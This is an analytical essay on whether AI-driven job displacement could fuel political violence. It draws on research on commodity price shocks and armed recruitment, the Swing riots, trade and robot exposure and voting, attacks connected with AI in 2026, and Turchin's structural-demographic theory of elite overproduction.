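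Surveys showed that rural wages fell along with the coffee price. Armed groups offered an alternative. The paramilitaries reportedly paid regular wages above the official minimum, and the main guerrilla army, the FARC, gave its members food and clothing, which some former fighters named as a reason to join in hard times. Dube and Vargas also used satellite images to check whether farmers had attracted violence by switching to coca, the raw material of cocaine. They found no extra coca planting in the coffee region.

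This is the most direct evidence that lower wages help armed groups recruit, but the effect is modest given that the price fell by more than two-thirds. The evidence also comes from a country that had already been at war for three decades and where the FARC alone had an estimated 16,000 to 20,000 fighters, so it shows cheaper recruits intensifying an existing war.

### Oil, mines and data centres

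Oil had the opposite effect in Colombia. Its price rose 137 per cent from 1998 to 2005, and Dube and Vargas estimate that this increased paramilitary attacks by an extra 13 per cent in the average oil-producing municipality and 27 per cent in municipalities that pipelines crossed.

Paramilitaries often drilled into the main oil pipeline and sold the oil on the black market. They also took money from local governments, whose revenue rose with the oil price. The mayors of six oil towns gave one group control of more than half their budgets. In another case, paramilitaries threatened officials into awarding public contracts to chosen firms, then took 30 per cent from the firms.

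*Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2020) is a meta-analysis of natural experiments on commodity prices and civil conflict. It collected 46 studies, 37 of which supplied enough data to combine. The estimates below give the change in conflict, in standard deviations, when a price rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies.

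| Commodity | Number of estimates | Average in these studies | Estimate for similar studies in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm products | 45 | −0.021 | −0.009 (could be zero) |
| Oil and gas | 13 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Minerals dug by hand | 16 | +0.004 | +0.004 (could be zero) |
| Minerals from commercial mines | 4 | 0.000 (could be zero) | +0.003 (could be zero) |
| All types, equally weighted | 88, including 10 for mixed goods | −0.001 (could be zero) | +0.004 (could be zero) |

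The estimated effects are small in absolute terms but can be large in percentage terms, because many of the places studied see little violence in a normal year. Applying the average oil estimate to Colombia, Blair and colleagues calculate that a 116 per cent rise in the oil price would increase paramilitary attacks by about 16 per cent.

The pattern mostly fits Dal Bó and Dal Bó's theory, since higher farm prices reduce conflict and higher oil prices increase it. But the effect can vary even for a single crop. Crost and Felter, in a study cited by Blair and colleagues, found that higher banana prices in the Philippines worsened conflict in areas with large plantations but not in areas with smaller farms, which use more labour.

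With minerals, it also matters how easily an armed group can take the wealth. Diamonds that people dig from riverbeds are valuable for their weight, need little skill or equipment to extract, and lie scattered over areas too large to guard. A commercial mine needs engineers and a way to refine or ship the ore. The price of that ore had no detectable effect on conflict, although four estimates are too few to settle the question. *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (Ciccone, 2025) cites research on 132 countries in which higher oil prices escalated conflict where the oil was on land and reduced it where the oil was offshore.

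By these standards, a data centre is more like a commercial mine or an offshore platform than a pipeline. It stands in one place behind a fence and needs a steady supply of electricity, cooling, engineers and spare parts. Its income comes from customers who could move to another provider if rebels took it over. The rebels could strip out and sell the chips, but that would bring in money only once.

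A thief can copy an AI model onto a few disks and easily carry it away, but still needs many chips to run it for paying customers. Unlike the owner of stolen oil, the model's owner keeps the original and can go on selling access to it.

Extortion seems more realistic than capture. The power lines that feed a data centre can run for long distances, as pipelines do. An armed group cannot tap them for computing power, but it can threaten to cut them unless the company pays.

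AI wealth could also become a prize through taxation. Once a government taxes a profitable AI industry, whoever controls the government controls that revenue, and the case of the Colombian mayors shows that armed groups can reach public funds without capturing any installations. This depends on the country having AI profits to tax. Where AI only takes away outsourcing contracts, the prize shrinks along with wages. If both the wage and the prize in the recruit's example fall by 20 per cent, peace holds because the gain from fighting is $1,600 and the cost is $1,900.

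### How firm is the evidence?

Some careful studies have found little or no link between economic shocks and conflict. *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (Bazzi and Blattman, 2011) examined how export prices affect conflict and coups, and found little evidence for the opportunity-cost theory and even less for the prize motive. There were weak signs that fighting eased as prices rose, which Bazzi and Blattman thought more consistent with governments using the extra revenue to strengthen the state. The version published in 2014 concluded that price shocks do not start new conflicts, even when the shocks are large and the country is at high risk.

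Ciccone reanalyzed Bazzi and Blattman's data, which cover 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007, and traced the missing effect to how they built their price index. Each country's index averages the world prices of its exports, weighted by how much of each it sells, and Bazzi and Blattman updated the weights as exports changed. If unrest drives coffee farmers off their land a few years before a war breaks out, coffee then counts for less in the index. The index can therefore move even if no world price has changed, so it doesn't measure prices alone.

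With fixed weights, a typical rise in farm prices over three years lowered the chance of a civil war starting by about 30 per cent, which is only about half a percentage point because such wars are rare. Fixed weights are better for isolating the effect of prices, and the result removes the most prominent exception to the finding on farm incomes. The result is still somewhat fragile, because the effect over the whole period and sample was no longer statistically significant when Ciccone used only the price of each country's main farm export. A combined index of mineral, metal, oil and gas prices mostly had no significant effect.

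Laville's *Internal Conflicts and Shocks* makes this research harder to apply to AI. It combines 2,464 estimates from 64 studies of areas within developing countries, and corrects for the fact that studies are less likely to be published if they don't find the expected effect. After this correction, farm income gains were still associated with less local conflict, but neither farm income losses nor windfalls from mining and oil had an effect on average.

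Laville's results give more support to the claim that rising incomes reduce conflict than to the claim that falling incomes increase it, and the second claim matters more here because AI job losses reduce incomes. However, Blair and colleagues, who covered fewer studies, found no sign of publication bias, and their positive effect for oil is inconsistent with Laville's finding on windfalls. Average effects can also hide differences between places, much as the table's average effect of zero for all commodities hides opposite effects for coffee and oil. Even so, if a 10 per cent pay rise reduces violence in a district, a 10 per cent pay cut will not necessarily increase it by the same amount.

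### Work guarantees and foreign aid

If lost income drives recruitment, replacing that income should reduce recruitment. India has tried this on a very large scale through its rural employment scheme, MGNREGA, which guarantees households 100 days of work a year at the minimum wage. *Can workfare programmes moderate violence?*, an article by the economist Thiemo Fetzer for the International Growth Centre, compares districts before and after the scheme arrived. Before the scheme, violence in a district depended on how good the monsoon had been, but this relationship disappeared once the scheme was in place.

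Other things changed in India during those years, and better policing could also have reduced violence. But that would not obviously explain why violence stopped depending on rainfall. The scheme resembles the $200 payment in the recruit's example, because people have to turn up for work to earn the money, which is hard to do while fighting in the forest.

Dal Bó and Dal Bó reach a similar conclusion from theory. In their model, a wage subsidy funded by a tax on capital reduces conflict, but a lump sum for everyone does not, because it does not make work more attractive relative to looting. A basic income that shared the profits of AI with fighters and civilians alike might ease anger, but it would not raise the opportunity cost of fighting. In practice, rebels in hiding might have trouble collecting it, which would make its effect closer to that of a wage subsidy.

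Poor governments tend to run short of money for such schemes just when people need help. Rich governments can borrow and spend more in a slump, but poor ones often have to cut spending because lenders consider them too risky. Savun and Tirone (2012), in *Exogenous Shocks, Foreign Aid, and Civil War*, point out that a shock to one export can therefore cost teachers and government contractors their income as well. When coffee prices collapsed in the late 1990s, Colombia reduced social spending, and rebel groups took advantage of the cuts to win over coffee farmers.

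Savun and Tirone expected foreign aid to help countries withstand economic shocks, because the amount a country receives does not depend on how its economy is doing that year. Using aid data for 1990 to 2004, they found that aid lowered the risk of civil war in countries hit by falling export prices. Their argument depends on the country already receiving aid when the shock arrives, because donors usually take too long to respond to a crisis.

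Donors may prefer to give to countries they consider stable, which would make aid look more effective than it is. Unlike a fall in the price of copper, an AI shock could also strain donor countries' budgets in the same years that it hits recipients, and aid might then shrink.

### From farm districts to office work

The farming studies come from places unlike those where AI is spreading fastest. In the studies that Blair and colleagues collected, the average country was 40 per cent as wealthy as the world as a whole and two-thirds more prone to conflict. In the table above, the average farm estimate across these studies is clearly negative, but a new study in a similar setting could find an effect of zero. Office work in a rich country differs much more from the settings studied, so the estimate is an even less reliable guide to what would happen there.

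Commodity shocks are also usually temporary, and part of the theory depends on their being so. Savun and Tirone explain that people give up less income by fighting during a slump, while the prize will regain its value later, so rebels have a reason to act before wages recover. If AI lowers wages permanently, rebels will no longer have that reason to hurry. But wages would stay lower relative to the prize, so armed groups would keep their recruiting advantage.

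Most within-country studies compare districts, so they show whether coffee towns became more violent than other towns, but not whether the whole country became more violent. A general loss of office jobs would affect many regions at once and reduce national tax revenue. These national effects could be larger or smaller than the local ones.

The workers at risk may also live away from the places where armed groups recruit. India and the Philippines have had rural insurgencies, but their call centres are in cities, and rural armed groups recruit mostly from villages. The income loss would have to reach the villages before it could affect recruitment there, for instance because relatives in the city stopped sending money home.

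High wages alone do not protect a rich country, because it also has more wealth to seize. Multiplying every dollar amount in the recruit's example by twenty gives a wage of $30,000, a personal cost of $14,000 and a prize of $400 million. Each fighter can then expect $40,000, which is less than the $44,000 total of the lost wage and the personal cost. A 20 per cent wage cut lowers that total to $38,000 and starts a war, as it did in the original example.

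If capable police and a loyal army reduce the rebels' chance of success from one in ten to one in 100, the expected share drops to $4,000. That is less than the personal cost alone, so even people with no income would not join. On this reasoning, AI could eliminate wages in a well-policed country without producing a rebel army, unless something also weakened the police and the army.

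## Displaced workers, protest and political violence in richer countries

Workers displaced by machines in countries with capable armies have rarely tried to overthrow the state. In early nineteenth-century England they broke the machines, and in recent decades they have mostly changed how they vote. These cases are a better guide to how AI might affect rich countries than the evidence on coffee prices in Colombia, although neither involved job losses as broad as some forecasters now expect.

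### Machine-breaking in England

The Luddites were skilled textile workers who destroyed machinery between 1811 and 1816, but their campaign never became a civil war. They wrecked nearly 1,000 knitting frames in the first three months. Few of them could vote, and trade unions were illegal. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent thousands of soldiers to the textile districts.

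A larger wave of unrest, the Swing riots, began in Kent in August 1830. It was named after the fictitious "Captain Swing" whose signature appeared on threatening letters. Farm workers and village craftsmen carried out more than 3,000 acts of arson, looting, machine-breaking and violence against the authorities. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. Threshing by hand, which separates grain from its husk, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. With a horse-driven machine, each worker could thresh about five times as much.

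In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They identified the machines from farm surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, then matched them to riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 26.1 per cent in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent in those without one.

That comparison could mislead, because farmers who feared their labourers may have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as a natural experiment. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. They also had fewer riots in 1830–1832, but no less unrest in earlier decades.

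The evidence that threshing machines led to riots is much stronger than the evidence for how many riots each one caused. Caprettini and Voth estimate about 6.4 more riots per extra machine when they use only the differences in machine numbers that soil explains, compared with 0.4 in a simple regression. The larger figure has a wide margin of error, from roughly 3 to 9.5, and is hard to take literally. At that rate, the roughly 600 machines in the data would have caused more than 3,800 riots, but there were only about 3,000. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, only 36 of which had advertised one, so there were probably several machines for every one recorded.

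Besides the machines, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium added to the unrest, and riots spread from one parish to the next. The link between machines and riots was weaker where people could more easily find other work. In the half of parishes nearer to a manufacturing town, it was a third as strong as in the more distant half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these two comparisons suggestive, because the soil method is too weak to use on half the sample.

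If the pattern holds for AI, the danger depends less on how many jobs disappear than on what other work the displaced workers can find. A labourer in 1830 could walk to a cotton town for work, but an office worker whose occupation shrinks has no obvious equivalent if AI affects most other office jobs at the same time.

The army put down the Swing riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though few were carried out. Caprettini and Voth cite research that connects the riots to the political reforms of the following years. The working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* also reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted, which would mean the rioters got some of what they wanted despite their defeat. The published article leaves out the claim about this slowdown, so that claim deserves less weight.

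### Imports, robots and votes

American factory workers who lost their jobs after 2000 had unemployment insurance and could vote. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 per cent in 2000 to 15.1 per cent in 2010, and American towns that made competing goods lost jobs that did not come back. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues studied how politics in these places changed. They measured each area's exposure to Chinese imports by how fast those imports grew in each industry and how many local people had worked in that industry at the start. To exclude the effects of changes in American demand, they used only the import growth that came from China's rising ability to export.

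The table compares an area at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th.

| Outcome | Difference in the more exposed area |
|---|---|
| Turnout of registered voters, 2002–2010 | +2.6 points |
| Chance of electing a Republican to the House of Representatives, 2002–2010 | +11.8 points |
| Campaign donations from left-wing donors, 2002–2010 | +35% |
| Campaign donations from moderate donors, 2002–2010 | +12% (could be zero) |
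| Campaign donations from right-wing donors, 2002–2010 | +23% |
| Fox News's share of the cable news audience, 2004–2012 | +5.2 points |
| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000–2008 | +0.9 points |

The 11.8-point figure overstates the change of opinion. The overall Republican share of the congressional vote hardly moved. Republicans seem to have won more seats by gaining votes in closely fought districts while losing them in safe ones. Exposed counties with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while exposed counties without one became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost in both kinds of county. Several of these estimates are barely statistically significant, and Autor and colleagues call their evidence of a realignment "strong though not definitive".

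The surge in imports was nearly over by 2008, but exposed districts did not begin electing more Republicans until 2010 and were still doing so in 2016. If AI has a similar effect, calm in the first few elections after a wave of layoffs will be weak evidence about the eventual political response.

Western European voters reacted to factory robots much as voters have reacted to imports. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) estimated each person's exposure from the jobs that similar people held in the region before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country adopted robots. According to a summary by Bocconi, their university, people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th.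 That is a large gap, since such parties averaged about 5 per cent support in the sample. It remained after the researchers controlled for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and exposure to globalisation.

Robot adoption in a country could itself depend on local politics or a local economic boom. To address this, the earlier *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) predicted each country's adoption from the pace in other countries. It also found that people exposed to robot adoption were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics.

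Loss of confidence in politics matters because people will express anger through elections only while they think elections can change something. Automation may also weaken other peaceful outlets, such as unions. In separate work on 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018, Anelli and co-authors found that union membership fell more in regions with more robots, mainly because employment moved from unionised industries to others. Still, the exposed voters in both bodies of research were taking part in politics, and in the United States more of them turned out to vote.

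These studies show that large, lasting and geographically concentrated job losses changed who won elections in countries where no insurgency followed. None of the studies measured violence, so they can't show that people voted instead of rebelling.

Colantone sees one advantage of robots over imports, because firms that adopt robots tend to be successful and a government can tax their profits and spend the money on the people who lose out. The same would be true of AI, as long as the profits arise in the country where the jobs disappear.

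### Why there was no armed revolt

Fearon and Laitin (2003) studied the outbreak of civil wars since 1945 and found that the richest fifth of countries were "practically immune", whatever their ethnic mix. A poor but ethnically uniform country (20th percentile of income, 80th of uniformity) had nearly an 18 per cent chance of a civil war starting within five years, compared with about 5 per cent for a richer, more diverse country with those percentiles reversed. Their explanation does not assume that people in rich countries are content.

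Rebels usually start with a few hundred or a few thousand lightly armed fighters, far fewer than the government has. They survive by hiding, because the police could arrest or kill them fairly quickly if their identities and locations were known. Mountains and bad roads make hiding easier. So do villages where everyone knows who has been talking to the police, because the rebels can punish informers. In a city, people can report rebels anonymously. This makes an insurgency of displaced office workers less likely, since most of them live in or near cities.

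Fearon and Laitin suggest three reasons why higher incomes make civil war less likely. Richer states have better police and soldiers, their roads and officials reach further into the countryside, and their young men give up more income by fighting. Fearon and Laitin could not cleanly separate these reasons, but they think the first two matter most, because the share of young men and male secondary schooling predict civil war less well than income does. They describe this evidence as consistent with their view but not conclusive.

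They also argue that grievances are too common to explain why war breaks out in some countries and years and not in others. On that view, even a steep rise in anger about AI would not bring a rich country much closer to civil war.

### Would a larger shock remove the protection?

In most of the countries and years that Fearon and Laitin studied, a richer country was also one where ordinary people earned more. AI could raise national income while lowering most people's pay. If state strength is what prevents civil war, a government that taxed AI profits could still pay its police even if most office jobs disappeared. If wages matter more, a country could be at risk despite a high average income. Past data can't show which explanation is right, because rich countries have hardly ever grown richer while most of their people lost their pay.

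Oil exporters are the closest comparison to a country that depends on AI revenue. Fearon and Laitin expected them to have weaker state administrations than other countries at the same income, because rulers with oil revenue have less need for officials across the country to collect taxes. A rich country would already have those officials when it came to depend on AI revenue, so any such weakening would probably take years.

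Data that start in 1945 also leave out the Great Depression, the largest unemployment shock that industrial countries have had. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, but the country had no civil war. The political damage was greater elsewhere. Autor and colleagues cite research finding that far-right movements did better in European countries with longer slumps. Austria had a few days of civil war in February 1934, but unemployment was only one of its many troubles, and its rival parties already had their own militias, which most rich countries now lack.

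Sustained violence can occur even in rich countries. Around 3,500 people died in three decades of conflict in Northern Ireland, which is part of one of the world's richest states. Fearon and Laitin count early British efforts there among the failures of well-equipped armies against insurgents. The conflict was about national allegiance and discrimination rather than technology, but it shows that an armed group with local support can hold out for decades against a government it cannot defeat.

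Richer countries seem best protected against an uprising of the unemployed, the danger people usually imagine. They are less reliably protected if the state itself divides. Fearon and Laitin treat instability in the central government as an opportunity for rebels, since a government whose factions are fighting each other is worse at finding rebels in hiding.

### The attacks of 2026

The conditions that protect rich countries from civil war do little to stop a lone attacker, who doesn't need a rural base, recruits or the prospect of sharing the spoils. In April 2026, two attacks connected with AI took place in the United States within a week.

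On 6 April someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note opposing data centres. Less than a week earlier, Gibson had supported a plan to build a data centre in the district. On 10 April a 20-year-old from Texas allegedly threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Two days later, after someone allegedly fired a shot towards Altman's house, police arrested two other people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun. That suspected offence does not establish a motive.

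The motives in the first two cases differ, but neither case is evidence that someone turned violent after losing work to AI. *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), from the Soufan Center, a security research group, traces the Altman suspect's online writing from an interest in AI safety to a belief that AI threatened humanity's existence, and then to praise for martyrdom. The suspect had joined a group that wants to pause AI development. That group and many other critics of AI have distanced themselves from the attack. The note in Indianapolis was about a data centre. People who live near data centres commonly complain about electricity bills, water, noise and how few jobs the centres bring.

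ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that on 8 July a judge in the Altman case set a date for a preliminary hearing, and that new details about the suspect's mental health emerged in court. Given those details, politics may explain less of the attack than it first appeared to.

The clearest act by an aggrieved worker that month was an alleged arson at a distribution centre in Ontario, California. Federal prosecutors say a warehouse worker set the fire while complaining on video about low pay. It caused an estimated $500 million in damage. The act had no stated connection with AI, and it does not show that automation caused the worker's resentment. But warehouses are among the workplaces most exposed to automation, and the case gives some idea of how much damage one resentful employee could do.

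Fear of extinction can lead to violence before AI has displaced any workers. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the worst disruption may come from the expectation of very advanced AI and not only from its effects, because people act on what they believe is coming. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which depositors who wrongly expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. If prosecutors are right about the Altman case, it fits this idea better than it fits any theory based on wages. Some attacks could therefore come without any warning sign in employment data.

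### Does AI create the conditions for violence?

The Soufan Center draws on a broader argument that Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of terrorism, published in April 2026 in the *CTC Sentinel*, a journal at the US Military Academy at West Point. Veilleux-Lepage asks whether AI changes society in ways that make violence more likely, even if no attacker uses it. Most research on AI and terrorism instead examines how violent groups might use the technology.

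In this argument, the possible grievances are of three kinds. Economic grievances include lost work, wealth concentrated in a few companies, and the environmental burden on towns with data centres. Institutional grievances include weak regulation, surveillance, the use of AI in war, and the fear that governments will not stop a catastrophe. Personal grievances include loneliness, the loss of an occupation that gave someone an identity, and direct harm, such as a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot.

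Veilleux-Lepage connects them through what he calls an accountability gap. For example, when an algorithm refuses a benefit claim, its designers have never heard of the claimant, and the official who passes on the decision did not make it. Because nobody is clearly responsible, people may direct their anger at visible targets, such as a chief executive, a local politician or a building. Rapid adoption makes this worse, because people who see no lawful way to get redress while institutions catch up are more likely to consider an unlawful one. Attackers may also turn to less protected people as prominent people improve their security.

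One objection, which Veilleux-Lepage also raises, is that hundreds of millions of people have some such grievance and almost none of them attack anyone. Veilleux-Lepage replies that grievance is necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because nearly every political attacker has a grievance and the three headings are broad enough to cover almost any complaint that involves AI.

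The April cases fit the headings better than they fit the accountability gap. Fear of extinction comes under institutions, and opposition to a data centre comes under the economy. But in both cases it was clear who had made the decision. Gibson had taken a public position on a particular project, so whoever fired the shots did not need a substitute target, and Altman runs the company that the suspect allegedly feared.

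Opponents of data centres also probably still have lawful channels open to them. According to figures cited by The Soufan Center, hundreds of local groups were active in 42 US states by the end of 2025. Opponents blocked or delayed projects worth about $98 billion between March and June 2025. Someone who lives near a proposed site can attend a council meeting and sometimes win, but a translator who has lost clients to AI has no comparable meeting. The argument about closed channels may therefore apply better to job losses than to the conflicts that have so far turned violent.

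False beliefs can also lead to attacks. In 2020 people in Britain destroyed about 90 mobile phone masts after rumours spread that 5G signals were connected with COVID-19, although nobody had lost a job to 5G. This supports Veilleux-Lepage's point that perceived harm can be enough to provoke attacks. It also suggests that such attacks are a poor measure of how much damage a technology has done. The attacks did not come close to endangering the British state.

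All of this also falls far short of civil conflict under the Uppsala definition. Isolated attacks could still matter if they frightened officials out of making decisions or prompted a crackdown, but they are a different problem from the civil wars that Fearon and Laitin studied.

### Public opinion

Young Americans and women under 50 view AI much less favourably than men over 50 do. An NBC News poll from March 2026 measured AI's net favourability, the share of people with a positive view minus the share with a negative one. Men over 50 were almost evenly split, at +2, but the figure was −41 for women under 50 and −44 for adults younger than 35.

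Veilleux-Lepage infers from these differences that opinion follows the risk of losing work. The differences match the payroll data in one respect, since workers in their early twenties are the group whose employment has fallen in exposed occupations. But young women and older men disagree about many things, and answers to a favourability question don't show why people dislike AI. In The Soufan Center's survey of hostile posts about AI, the most common complaints included the concentration of wealth and the indifference of elected officials, and fear of automation was often mixed with a general dislike of corporations.

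Disliking AI is different from supporting violence. In December 2024, a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare. About a week later, an Emerson College poll found that 41 per cent of voters aged 18 to 29 thought the killing completely or somewhat acceptable. The Altman attack also drew messages of support online, but far fewer than Thompson's killing. Few people who tell a pollster that a killing was acceptable would plan one themselves, but public approval could encourage the rare person who is already considering it.

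How governments treat peaceful opponents may affect how many of them turn to violence. Research on the anti-nuclear movements of the 1970s and 1980s found that governments which talked to opponents early and made concessions avoided the worst escalation, while those which dismissed or repressed them faced more radical movements. In 1977, French police killed a protester and injured more than 100 others at a demonstration against a reactor at Creys-Malville, and parts of the movement later turned to sabotage. Some governments may have used force because they faced more radical movements to begin with, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of repression. It still suggests that treating critics of data centres, most of whom are peaceful, as potential terrorists could push some of them towards violence.

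## Unemployed professionals and the theory of state breakdown

Police and soldiers protect a rich country from rebels only while the people who command them stay united. Structural-demographic theory tries to explain why those people sometimes split. The sociologist Jack Goldstone set it out in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991), and Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to history, later applied it to the modern United States. In this theory, poverty leads to revolution only when elites are also divided. Some writers therefore expect AI to be more destabilising than earlier machines, because it threatens educated workers.

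### Slow pressures and sudden triggers

Goldstone compared revolutions to earthquakes. Pressure builds over decades, and researchers can measure it, but the event that releases it is almost impossible to predict. The Arab Spring, for example, began after a Tunisian fruit seller set himself on fire.

Goldstone's main case was the English Civil War of the 1640s. *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability* (Turchin, 2013) summarises his argument that a long period of population growth had left England with more workers than jobs. In Turchin's general model, wages then lag behind economic growth, employers keep more of what the economy produces, and more people grow rich enough to expect a place in the elite. This leads to elite overproduction, in which elites and would-be elites outnumber the positions available to them. Average elite incomes fall, and rivals become less willing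 to cooperate. Some of the losers become "counter-elites", who turn against the system and can lead discontented workers.

### The political stress index

Goldstone combined these pressures in a single index, which Turchin modified:

political stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

| Component | Formula | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilisation potential | (1/w) × urban share of the population × share aged 20–29 | w: a typical worker's wage divided by GDP (total economic output) per head |
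| Elite mobilisation potential | (1/ε) × E/(sN) | ε: average elite income divided by GDP per head; E: number of elites; N: population; s: government employees per head |
| State fiscal distress | (Y/G) × D | Y: government debt; G: GDP; D: public distrust of the state |

City life makes it easier for people to act together, and people in their twenties are easier to radicalise. E is the number of elites and sN is the number of government posts, so E/(sN) is the number of elites competing for each post. The index has no unit and no threshold at which a state breaks down, so only its changes over time are meaningful.

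### What happens when graduate jobs shrink

The index does not directly include jobs in private firms. If a law firm replaces its junior staff with AI, the loss affects the index only if it lowers average elite income. Hypothetically, if AI cut that average by 20 per cent relative to GDP per head, the government cut its posts per head by 10 per cent, and the displaced graduates still counted as elites, elite mobilisation potential would rise to 1/(0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 1.39 times its old value.

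| Situation | Mass | Elite | State | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Graduates lose pay and posts | 1 | 1.39 | 1 | 1.39 |
| Workers' relative wages also fall 10% | 1.11 | 1.39 | 1 | 1.54 |
| Debt and distrust also rise 10% each | 1.11 | 1.39 | 1.21 | 1.87 |
| Graduates lose pay and posts; distrust falls 28% | 1 | 1.39 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Separately, the three kinds of pressure would raise the index by 11, 39 and 21 per cent, or 71 per cent in total. Together they raise it by 87 per cent, because the index multiplies them. The loss of graduate jobs is therefore more dangerous in a country whose government is already indebted and distrusted. A trusted government can offset a good deal of elite frustration.

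Multiplying the components is an assumption, and it oddly implies that a state with almost no debt would score close to zero however many discontented lawyers it had. The United States had no fiscal crisis before its Civil War, so Turchin held the fiscal component constant when he modelled the period.

The example also assumes that AI lowers average elite income, but it could raise it. Turchin's model gives the elites everything that does not go to workers:

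ε = (1 − λw)/e

Here λ is the share of the population that works, about one half, and e is the share that belongs to the elite. If AI cuts the relative wage w from 1 to 0.9, the amount left for the elites grows from 0.50 to 0.55, so their average income rises by 10 per cent. Mass mobilisation potential rises by 11 per cent and elite mobilisation potential falls by 9 per cent, so the index rises by only 1 per cent.

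In this model, most of the pressure comes later, as low wages allow more people to get rich and join the elite. Doubling the number of elites quadruples elite mobilisation potential, because they compete for the same posts and also divide the same income. The formula therefore gives more weight to newly rich people seeking influence than to unemployed law graduates, although the argument about AI is mostly about the graduates.

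### Why educated workers might be more dangerous

In his 2023 essay *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, Turchin notes that the number of horses in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960 as engines replaced them, and that this caused no unrest because horses have no social power. American men without degrees have some, but their wages have stagnated since the 1970s, and without leaders of their own they have mostly been able to do no more than vote for populists. People with advanced degrees, by contrast, have the skills and contacts to organise. Turchin expects AI to cause a destabilising shock that lasts perhaps a decade.

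Turchin worries most about lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 per 1,000 in 2010. Their starting salaries have split into two groups, with about a quarter of law graduates earning around $190,000 and about half earning around $60,000, often with large student debts. Goldman Sachs has estimated that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal work. Turchin notes that Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were lawyers, as were Lincoln and Gandhi. But a law degree is also a common route into peaceful politics, and these examples do not show how likely an unemployed lawyer is to become a revolutionary.

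Small Wars Journal's *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (2025), by Timothy Heath of the RAND Corporation, extends the argument to civil war. Heath imagines artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as people across a broad range of tasks, replacing lawyers, analysts and programmers. The displaced professionals turn against the leaders who backed the technology and appeal to workers whose living standards have already stagnated. The government tries to suppress them, and civil war or revolution follows. Heath thinks liberal democracies could be especially vulnerable because they are less willing to control surplus elites through purges and violence.

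The last step is the weakest. Heath notes that elites have networks in the army, the government and business, which would help them overcome the advantages that states usually have over rebels. But the people affected so far are mostly junior. The 19 per cent employment gap in occupations exposed to AI is among Americans in their early twenties, few of whom have any influence over generals. They would have to win over officers and officials who still had their jobs, and Heath does not explain why those people would change sides.

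### The forecast for 2020

In 2010 Turchin predicted in *Nature* that the next decade would probably be "a period of growing instability in the United States and western Europe". Collective violence in Western countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years, so he was predicting a reversal. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, checked the prediction against an international archive of political events. They counted peaceful anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people and riots involving more than 100. Both became about ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010. Britain followed the same pattern, and unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain.

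The forecast was right about the direction, even though the archive data ended in 2018 and so excluded the riots of 2020 and the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. But this result only modestly supports a theory of revolution and civil war. After 2010, peaceful demonstrations in the United States were five times as common as riots, whereas riots had dominated in the late 1960s. Turchin and Korotayev sensibly chose these measures because revolutions and purges are too rare in Western democracies to analyse statistically, but a march of a few hundred people is also a normal part of democratic politics.

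They also compared the archive with a second database, but only up to 2010, so the evidence for the rise after that year comes from a single source. Only the American and British forecasts came from fully developed models. Unrest rose in five countries at once, so a shared cause, such as the financial crisis of 2008 or the spread of social media, might explain the rise just as well as elite overproduction does. The stress index deliberately leaves out influences from abroad.

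American political violence had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so simply extending this 50-year cycle also put the next peak around 2020, without any data on wages or elites. Turchin and Korotayev see the cycle as a separate force that adds to the structural pressures. There was no peak in 1820, which they attribute to favourable conditions at the time. Since both the cycle and the structural pressures pointed to 2020, we cannot tell from that year's events which explanation was right.

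### Who counts as elite?

In *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk argues that Turchin's definition of the elite changes to suit the case. He quotes Francis Fukuyama's complaint that the word sometimes refers to the richest 1 per cent, sometimes to the richest 10 per cent, and sometimes to any professional with a degree. Mounk tests both a broad and a narrow definition.

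Mounk finds little sign of a surplus if the elite includes all graduates. Median household income was $117,600 for Americans with a bachelor's degree and $172,100 for those with a professional degree, compared with $80,610 for all households. About 5 per cent of recent graduates were unemployed. Graduates were no more likely to be in jobs that did not need a degree than they were three decades earlier.

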